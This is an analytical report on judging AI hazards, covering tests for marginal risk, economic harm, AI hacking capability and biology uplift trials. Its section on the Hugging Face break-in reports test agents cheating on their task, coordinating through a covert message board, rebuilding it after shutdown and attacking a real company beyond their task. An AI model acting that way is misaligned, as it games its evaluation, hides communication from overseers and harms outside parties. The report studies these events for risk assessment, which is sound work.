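The damage has to be large enough to meet the threshold for serious harm, but whether anyone can stop or reverse it matters nearly as much. A company can withdraw a faulty product after the first complaints. Pannu and colleagues want tests to concentrate on pandemics and similar disasters partly because there may be little chance to stop them once they begin. An attack that does $10 billion of damage in a day would reach the threshold before anyone could respond, whereas one that does $1 billion a month would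 take ten months, which gives people time to respond.

Where attackers and defenders gain the same ability, as with finding software flaws, the comparison has to include how quickly each side can use it. A criminal can exploit a new flaw the same afternoon, while the company that makes the software has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and persuade thousands of customers to install it. Karnofsky similarly allows that defenders might catch up in the long run but still suffer significant damage first.

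A cheap countermeasure can make a hazardous advance manageable if people use it. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread partly through a Windows flaw that many companies hadn't fixed, although Microsoft had released a free patch three months earlier. The test should therefore cover how likely people are to use a countermeasure, as well as whether one is available.

### Adapting the tests to the economy

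Some of these tests need rewording for economic hazards, because there may be no attacker. A company that replaces its call centre with software isn't trying to hurt anyone, and neither is a bank that buys a trading model. OpenAI's requirement that the harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy would also exclude most job losses, because they take months or years and governments can partly make up for them.

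For jobs, the main test is whether change comes faster than people can adjust. Suppose an occupation employs 1 million people, and 40,000 of them retire or change careers each year. If AI removes 30,000 of the jobs a year, employers can shrink the workforce without dismissing anyone, though young people will find fewer openings. If it removes 200,000 a year, about 160,000 people who would otherwise have stayed have to leave each year. Equally capable AI could produce either outcome, depending on how fast employers adopt it.

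It also matters how many firms an advance affects at once. If one insurer's AI model misprices its policies, customers can go to a competitor, but if 300 insurers build their systems on the same model, all may make the same mistake in the same week. Kapoor and colleagues call this dependence "monoculture" and compare it with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk because so many used the same chip designs. They think open-weight models may reduce the problem, since users can customise them more. If so, publishing a model's weights could increase the danger from misuse but reduce the danger of many firms failing together.

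The third question is whether losses spread. If AI lets a new firm take $10 billion of sales from an old one, the old firm's owners are poorer, but its customers may be getting a better product, and society may have lost nothing. But if the old firm has borrowed heavily and can't repay its lenders, who then stop lending to healthy businesses, an initial loss of the same size causes further losses among people who had nothing to do with AI.

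Marginal risk also applies to the economy. If a factory would have closed anyway because it had lost its customers, AI didn't cause the job losses, even if the owners bought AI software shortly before closing.

### Are threat paths just guesses?

Older industries have much better numerical safety standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that US aviation has a standard of no more than one failure per billion flight-hours for faults that would prevent a safe flight and landing. AI developers have nothing comparable and mostly use a model's ability as a stand-in for risk. This leaves out much of what determines whether harm happens, such as who the attackers are and how well society can defend itself.

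Writing down the path from an AI advance to harm makes the guesses visible, so that other people can check them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining scenarios, which trace the causes from hazard to harm, with numerical estimates. Researchers can then test individual steps. CSIS describes one study in which AI helped non-experts write feasible laboratory instructions and another in which it had no significant effect on whether people completed the laboratory work. Together, the studies suggest that the laboratory work was the bottleneck for the models of the time, though neither estimates the chance of an attack.

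A government that decides without a threat path also has to guess how likely the threat is. It assumes a low probability if it ignores the threat and a high one if it bans a model.

### What about paths nobody has thought of?

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method can't deal with "unknown unknowns". Any set of tests that begins with a named threat has this weakness. For example, a list that included only human attackers would have missed a case CSIS reports, in which OpenAI models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI closed the gaps and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their means of communication.

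Other industries have methods for finding overlooked hazards. Ziosi and colleagues describe one in which engineers take each part of a system and ask what would happen if there were "more", "less" or none of something. Another starts from a disaster and works backwards to possible causes. This second method suits AI better than methods that require a complete description of the system, but it works poorly when causes reinforce one another, as with competition between companies. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers can study how people use a model after its release and consult experts from fields not yet on their lists.

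These methods will reduce surprises but not eliminate them. Karnofsky's partial answer to the remaining ones is to watch for a few broad abilities that could produce many dangers at once. That is one reason he includes automated AI research, even though it harms nobody directly.

### Can marginal risk creep up unnoticed?

Suppose each new model raises the risk of some disaster by 5% over the previous model, and companies only worry about increases above 10%. No single model would cause concern, but after ten of them the risk would be 63% higher. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

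*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline compares a model with the technology available at a fixed date, such as 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises whenever a riskier model is released. Developers often don't make clear which baseline they are using.

Comparisons with competitors are especially doubtful. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers a company that weakens its safeguards because a rival has already released a similar model with weaker ones. The company may misjudge the rival's model because it can't examine it properly. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot giving bad medical advice adds to the damage even if the first was just as bad.

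Gradual increases in risk from one release to the next are harder to correct with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects justifying each open release by comparing it with the previous one. The comparison can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that users can later weaken a model's safeguards further by retraining it, so it recommends defining in advance what would trigger a new evaluation.

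The post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects marginal risk as a test. It describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic, and argues that other fields probably wouldn't judge such a danger by comparing it with what others are doing. Ziosi and colleagues cite a field that does make such comparisons, European transport regulation, where one principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But that rule allows no increase in risk, whereas AI companies use marginal risk to justify small increases, so the precedent supports the critics more than the companies.

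Most of the difficulty goes away if people use the two baselines for different purposes. A company deciding whether withholding a model would prevent any harm has to consider what is already available elsewhere. To assess how dangerous AI has become, a government needs a fixed date, because a model may add almost nothing to last month's models and still belong to a group that has made the world much more dangerous since 2023. The fixed baseline is therefore better for judging whether a type of advance is hazardous. One drawback is that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, but those changes are easier to allow for than a baseline that moves with every release.

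### The seven tests

An advance with no credible path to serious harm needs no further testing unless new evidence appears. The other tests are matters of degree, and a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. For example, a small increase in each attacker's chance of success can matter if thousands of people are trying, and a very effective countermeasure can outweigh a large increase.

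| Test | For security | For the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Threat path | Can anyone name the actor, the harm and the steps between? | Can anyone explain how AI would cause the loss? |
| Bottleneck | Does the advance ease the step that stops most attempts, or help at every step? | Does it remove what was holding back adoption, such as cost or errors? |
| Marginal risk | How much harm does it add to what existing tools allow, measured from a fixed date? | How much loss does it add to what would have happened anyway? |
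| Reach | How many more people who want to do harm can now succeed? | How many firms or workers does it affect at once? |
| Damage | Could it reach $10 billion or a similar loss of life or order, and can anyone stop or reverse it? | Is it faster than people can adjust, and do losses spread to others? |
| Defence | Do defenders gain as much, and as quickly, as attackers? | Do new jobs and cheaper goods make up for the losses in time? |
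| Countermeasure | Is there a cheap one, and will people use it? | Can firms or governments limit the damage cheaply, and will they? |

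## Why did hacking become a hazard before other fields?

Hacking was the first field in which an AI model clearly removed a bottleneck for attackers. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner did not intend, and an exploit is a working program that takes advantage of that flaw. By early 2026 AI had become good at finding vulnerabilities, but it could rarely write exploits, which still required scarce human skill. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could do both.

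### Why software came first

Hackers work entirely digitally, so they need only a working exploit and a target on the internet. By contrast, somebody who uses AI to design a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory, and a company with a new AI product still has to win customers.

It is also easy to tell whether an attack has worked. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, cites Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who points out that an exploit either works or fails and that automated tools handle such a clear signal well. AI companies improve their models partly by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds, so progress tends to be fastest where a computer can check the answers. A computer can tell within seconds whether a program has crashed, whereas testing a new drug takes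 years.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without help, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had not set out to train the model to hack, and the same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. A company therefore can't easily build a much better programming assistant without also building a better hacking tool. Programming assistants are among the most profitable AI products, so many companies are likely to end up with models that can hack, whether they want them or not.

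### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The new model was Claude Mythos Preview. In about a month of testing, Carlini and colleagues used it to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Finding it took a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total.

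The larger change was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in one component of the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to look for serious flaws and had a complete exploit the next morning. If engineers without security training can do that, many more people may be able to carry out sophisticated attacks.

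Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before other people had similar models. The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly the first month, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

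Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 as high or critical severity.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
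| Confirmed as real, and as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of more than a quarter of the flaws that people checked. The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for them immediately.

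Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, partly because the update came early. The software industry normally allows 90 days for a repair before anyone publishes the details, and most of that time had not yet passed. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers issued without an announcement. But it accepts that there are too few people to do the work. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

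Repairs went much faster when companies were fixing their own code. Business customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That model was weaker than Mythos Preview, which suggests that the number of people available to test and install repairs now matters more than the quality of the AI.

The security company Palo Alto Networks got results similar to Anthropic's. It ran its own automated system on 3,915 open-source projects for two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). Of these, 99.4% had not been reported before.

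### How fast is the ability growing?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can finish unaided. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*), which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

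A separate study by Lyptus Research, conducted with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two groups used different tasks and success rates, so their rough agreement makes both estimates more credible.

The exact figures are less certain than the direction. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it relied on experts' guesses of how long most of its tasks would take. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure its limit. AISI also capped each model's computation, which makes the models look weaker than they are. But the tasks are self-contained puzzles, and navigating a company's messy network while its staff try to stop the intruder may be considerably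 harder.

AISI's "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks, come somewhat closer to a real attack. Mythos Preview completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range named Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route that the designers left open on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result shows what somebody could do after stealing such a model or getting round its safeguards. An ordinary customer could do less. Still, reliable success against this better-defended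 network came only eight months after the first success against a weakly defended one. Progress of this kind changes the risk for all organisations, according to NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company although nobody had told them to. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

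On 8 July OpenAI started a test of hacking skill, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one set up a message board in software that they all shared. About 1,200 agents found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it within five days. They organised themselves into what Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls "a sprawling hierarchy", in which some agents assigned work to others.

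About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, more than to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but their messages show that they expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway.

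The investigation's broad account seems reliable, but its exact numbers may not be. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say they flagged any important removals. They spent six days at the company, and the records they received were missing some of the agents' activity. They also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

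Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page technical account on the same day in August. According to Mastercard, an OpenAI researcher announced at a security conference that month that the company was slowing its research to improve security, starting with closer monitoring of its agents.

Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI had given agents internet access for one of its tests, and a few of them took sustained action against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls and had resumed most of its work by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

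A break-in at one company falls far short of $10 billion in damage. OpenAI was also testing the agents' ability to hack and had given some of them tasks they couldn't complete. These unusual conditions make the break-in weak evidence that an office assistant will start attacking other firms. But it undermines the comforting assumption that the number of attacks depends on how many people want to do harm, since nobody wanted to do harm in this case.

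### Has the damage reached $10 billion?

No published figure shows that AI-assisted hacking has done $10 billion of damage, but the records are poor and most loss figures cover a period before Mythos Preview.

The most detailed list of cases is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It had 289 entries by 17 November 2026. It classes 146 as confirmed, usually because the AI company, the victim or a government said the attackers had used AI. Another 110 have strong evidence of AI use, and in the remaining 33 it is only suspected.

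| Year | Reported cases | AI did at least part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The number of cases has risen quickly, but so has interest in the subject. The compilers warn that they are counting what people noticed and wrote up, so cases that victims keep quiet about are missing. Only 57 of the cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. The list also includes scams with fake voices and videos, which aren't hacking in the usual sense.

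The change in AI's role is harder to explain by publicity alone. In 2024, AI only assisted a person, for instance by writing a message or some code. In 2026, it carried out part of the attack itself in almost half of the reported cases, although reporters may well prefer such stories. AI ran the whole attack in only 25 of the 289 cases.

The database doesn't add up losses. The FBI first tried to do so in its report on 2025, and counted $893 million in losses from complaints that mentioned AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams made up $632 million of that, which leaves at most $261 million for hacking and all other crimes in which a victim mentioned AI.

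The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and they very likely are, because victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. But the true total would have to be more than eleven times the reported one to reach $10 billion. Another check is to count all data breaches, whether or not AI was involved. IC3, the FBI's centre for complaints about internet crime, recorded $435 million in losses from data breaches in 2025 and a further $1.3 billion from breaches of personal data. Even if criminals had used AI in every one, the losses would add up to about a sixth of the threshold. These figures include only losses reported to the FBI, so we can infer little from them about the rest of the world.

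Most of the money lost to online crime goes to people who deceive their victims rather than break into computers. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the $21 billion in losses the FBI counted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

Higher figures come from a study sponsored by IBM (2026), which sells security software. The study covered 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. It found that attackers had used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and that these breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for breaches in general.

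It would take about 1,700 breaches at $6 million each to reach $10 billion, which is not implausible worldwide. But AI didn't cause all of that cost, since many of the attackers would presumably have got in without it. If AI adds only the difference of about $1 million between these breaches and others, it would take about 10,000. AI may not account for even that difference, because the criminals who use it may be more likely to target rich companies, where breaches would have been expensive anyway.

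### Why has there been no wave of attacks?

Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks, and that the same was true in November.

One likely reason is that most criminals don't need new vulnerabilities, so they gain little from AI that finds them. In the research that THE Journal summarises, much of it from security vendors, the main dangers were still stolen passwords, deceptive emails and badly configured systems. AI made these attacks faster without replacing them. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), attackers will probably keep their present goals and use AI to pursue them faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

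This is reassuring only about ordinary crime. New vulnerabilities matter much more for attacks on well-protected targets, such as a bank's core systems or a large software company's update service, where easier methods don't work. One such attack could do far more damage than hundreds of ordinary break-ins.

Restricted access is another likely reason. In May Anthropic had still not released any model as capable as Mythos Preview, and said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release one safely. But in July AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If the quiet depends mainly on keeping the strongest models away from criminals, it should not last long.

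The public also learns of attacks after a delay. Spies in particular try to stay hidden, and a government that used AI to break into a foreign power company's network this summer would have good reason to do nothing noticeable for years.

The NCSC does not expect the quiet to continue. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The agency thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until somebody pays. An attack on a single water company could fulfil the agency's forecast while doing far less than $10 billion in damage.

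### Will defenders win in the end?

Many specialists think AI will eventually make software safer, including some who are alarmed about the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor base this view largely on the precedent of fuzzers, which ended up helping defenders more than attackers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they add that early internet worms, which spread by themselves between computers, did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, building safer browsers and getting better at patching, and governments didn't restrict access to computers.

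Anthropic's forecast is similar. Carlini and colleagues also cite fuzzers, and expect powerful models to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can remove flaws before releasing their software. But they say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" either way.

Defenders will probably regain their advantage, because a program contains a limited number of serious flaws and its owner can search for them first. The owner has full access to the code, can use as much computing power as it is willing to buy, and needs to fix each flaw only once. If a company removes nearly all the serious flaws before release, an attacker with an equally good model will find little. Machine-checked proofs, which can show that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw, would add to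 the defenders' advantage.

The new models differ from fuzzers in two important ways, though. First, they find flaws that fuzzers missed. Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, that had escaped every fuzzer and human reviewer, although the flaw was not very dangerous. Second, and more importantly, a fuzzer only reports that a program has failed, and someone with rare skills then has to work out how to exploit the failure. The shortage of people with those skills used to protect everyone, including those who were slow to patch.

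NCSC officials emphasise different sides of the question. According to Martin, the NCSC's annual report says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", since they own the systems and can monitor and change them. Chismon argued six weeks earlier that attackers can use AI more freely for now. An attacker who fails can usually try again, but a defender's AI that installs a faulty patch or blocks the wrong connection can shut down the business it is meant to protect, so a person has to approve each step.

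These positions are compatible because defence involves two different jobs. Finding a flaw in code gives defenders the same clear signal it gives attackers, and AI has already made that job much faster. Installing the repair on thousands of live systems gives no such signal, and AI has helped much less with it. This is consistent with IBM's survey, in which more than half of the organisations used AI agents to detect or contain attacks, but only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities.

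### Who gets the patch last?

Faster discovery of flaws can make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe, at least for a while. When a company issues a patch, it also reveals that the old version has a flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched.

Suppose criminals used to need 40 days to write an exploit after a patch came out, and a hospital takes 60 days to install patches. The hospital is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 59 days, even though its staff work as fast as before. A bank that installs patches within five days used to have no exposure, and would now be exposed for up to four days. If there are also ten times as many patches, both have ten times as many of these gaps, and the hospital may well fall further behind.

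Late patching is already common. The NCSC says that even hackers linked to foreign governments often got in through flaws that already had patches. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", which includes using systems long after their makers stopped supporting them. Makers won't patch those systems, however many flaws AI finds in them. *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (NCSC, 2026) told organisations to get ready for a surge of patches, but a small school with one part-time technician may have little capacity to spare.

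Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient on its own, and want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well as technology companies. Britain has allocated £70 million ($93 million) to a centre that will search for vulnerabilities across its infrastructure and economy, and £60 million ($80 million) to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. In IBM's follow-up survey, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what frontier models can do. These plans are a hopeful sign, but replacing old equipment can take years, and the poorest organisations are the least likely to have made any plans.

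The most plausible way for hacking to do $10 billion of damage before the end of 2029 is therefore another attack like NotPetya, which reached that figure. Such an attack would need one serious flaw in widely used software and thousands of organisations that hadn't yet installed the fix, but not an AI that can defeat the best defences in the world. AI is making such flaws much easier to find and exploit, while most of those organisations are patching at about the same speed as before.

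## Which advances in biology, chemistry and nuclear science are dangerous?

Biology is the most dangerous of these fields because an engineered disease could spread by itself and AI can already help with much of the work that isn't physical. A chemical weapon harms only the people its poison reaches, and the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting material that AI can't supply. In all three fields, unlike in hacking, an attacker has to make something physical, so a model's knowledge is a poor guide to what a person could do with it.

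### Advice and design

General models such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain a technique, write laboratory instructions and suggest why an experiment failed. Specialised tools design molecules, proteins and, more recently, entire genomes (a genome is an organism's complete set of genetic instructions).

Novices gain mostly from advice, since they can't do much with a protein design they can't interpret. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI makes biological information easier for non-experts to get, but their lack of laboratory skill remains a significant barrier. Trained scientists already have that skill, and the review suggests that AI can help them work in neighbouring fields they don't know. A state can hire scientists in every relevant field, so it mainly gains speed and new designs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)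 cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that frontier models could accelerate them.

| Who | What a general model adds | What a design tool adds | What AI doesn't supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Explanations, plans, help with mistakes | Little without training | Materials, equipment, practised hands |
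| Trained scientist | Knowledge of neighbouring fields, speed | New designs to test | Materials, laboratory testing |
| State | Speed | New designs in large numbers | Laboratory testing and, for nuclear weapons, the material |

### What the uplift trials measured

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI system with similar people who don't. Early trials found little effect. According to the review, an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

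Later trials found large gains in written work. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one in which non-experts wrote instructions for laboratory work with viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2.8 to 7.9. AISI scores AI-written instructions out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It has checked a selection of them in a real laboratory.

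Having 4.7 times the odds of success means having a success rate less than 4.7 times as high. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written feasible instructions (odds of one to four), the AI group's success rate would be about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found similar results for biology problems solvable on a computer. The study included ten people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores for comparison.

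None of these people had to do any laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest trial that required it, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

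The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that represent stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction in the techniques. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three central tasks, which was the main outcome measured.

This result is very imprecise. Based on the confidence interval, AI could have done anything from cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With only nine finishers, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

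The other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.

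| Study | What people had to do | Result with AI, relative to the internet alone | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Write feasible laboratory instructions | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Solve biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | Finish three central laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely | 0.24 to 2.62 |
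| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | Succeed at a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A real attacker would have to obtain the materials and a laboratory, which the trial supplied. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives some idea of how much uplift would be alarming. Its forecasters thought an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper limit in the 2025 trial was roughly half that fivefold figure.

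*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes reliability among its criteria, meaning that a model's help must lead to success at a given rate across users. This criterion is reasonable for judging a product, but it could understate the danger of a pandemic, which would need only one success among many attempts.

### Was hands-on skill the real obstacle?

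The usual explanation for the laboratory result is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

But the models also gave a lot of wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing materials, which required no laboratory skill. The original study had credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 used a workable combination and method in their final attempt, and 12 succeeded.

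The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implies. It would probably have been lower if everyone had received good advice, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Still, bad advice seems to explain much of the failure, and AI companies can fix it much more easily than they can fix a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

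Some biosecurity specialists think tacit knowledge was always overrated as a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes basic skills, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years to develop and includes diagnosing failures that nobody has documented. The paper notes that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, engineer biological systems for one international competition.

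The 2025 trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or AI. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the central sequence, even with everything provided. Each skill may be easy enough to learn, but a beginner who needs all of them in one project faces a considerable barrier.

### How much have newer models changed this?

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from the second half of 2026. According to METR (2026), the mid-2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Companies now release new frontier models every few months, so they will usually have replaced the models tested in a year-long trial by the time its results are published.

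The most recent trial is small and covers only planning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how much an early version of the Beam model and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped novices plan work on a dangerous virus. The difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the others. The trial can't support the report's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect and comparing two AI models doesn't show how much either helps beyond what novices can find on the internet.

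Tests of the models alone show clearer progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tests are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real risks. By 2025, every frontier model that the UK AI Security Institute tested could beat human experts at questions about failed experiments. That year, models also beat experts for the first time at giving advice based on photographs of laboratory work. This could matter a good deal for beginners, who may not know how to describe what has gone wrong, but 40% of the AI group in the 2025 trial never uploaded an image.

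The pace of progress has varied between releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship model as highly capable in biology, but reports mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Those earlier models were far newer than the ones in the laboratory trial, so this comparison is weak evidence about the total change since mid-2025.

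Anthropic makes the strongest claim, that its Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. This is the company's own judgement, and its announcement gives no figures. But Anthropic released the model with almost all biology questions blocked, which annoyed paying customers, so its worry is probably sincere. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, cutting biology-related blocks by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

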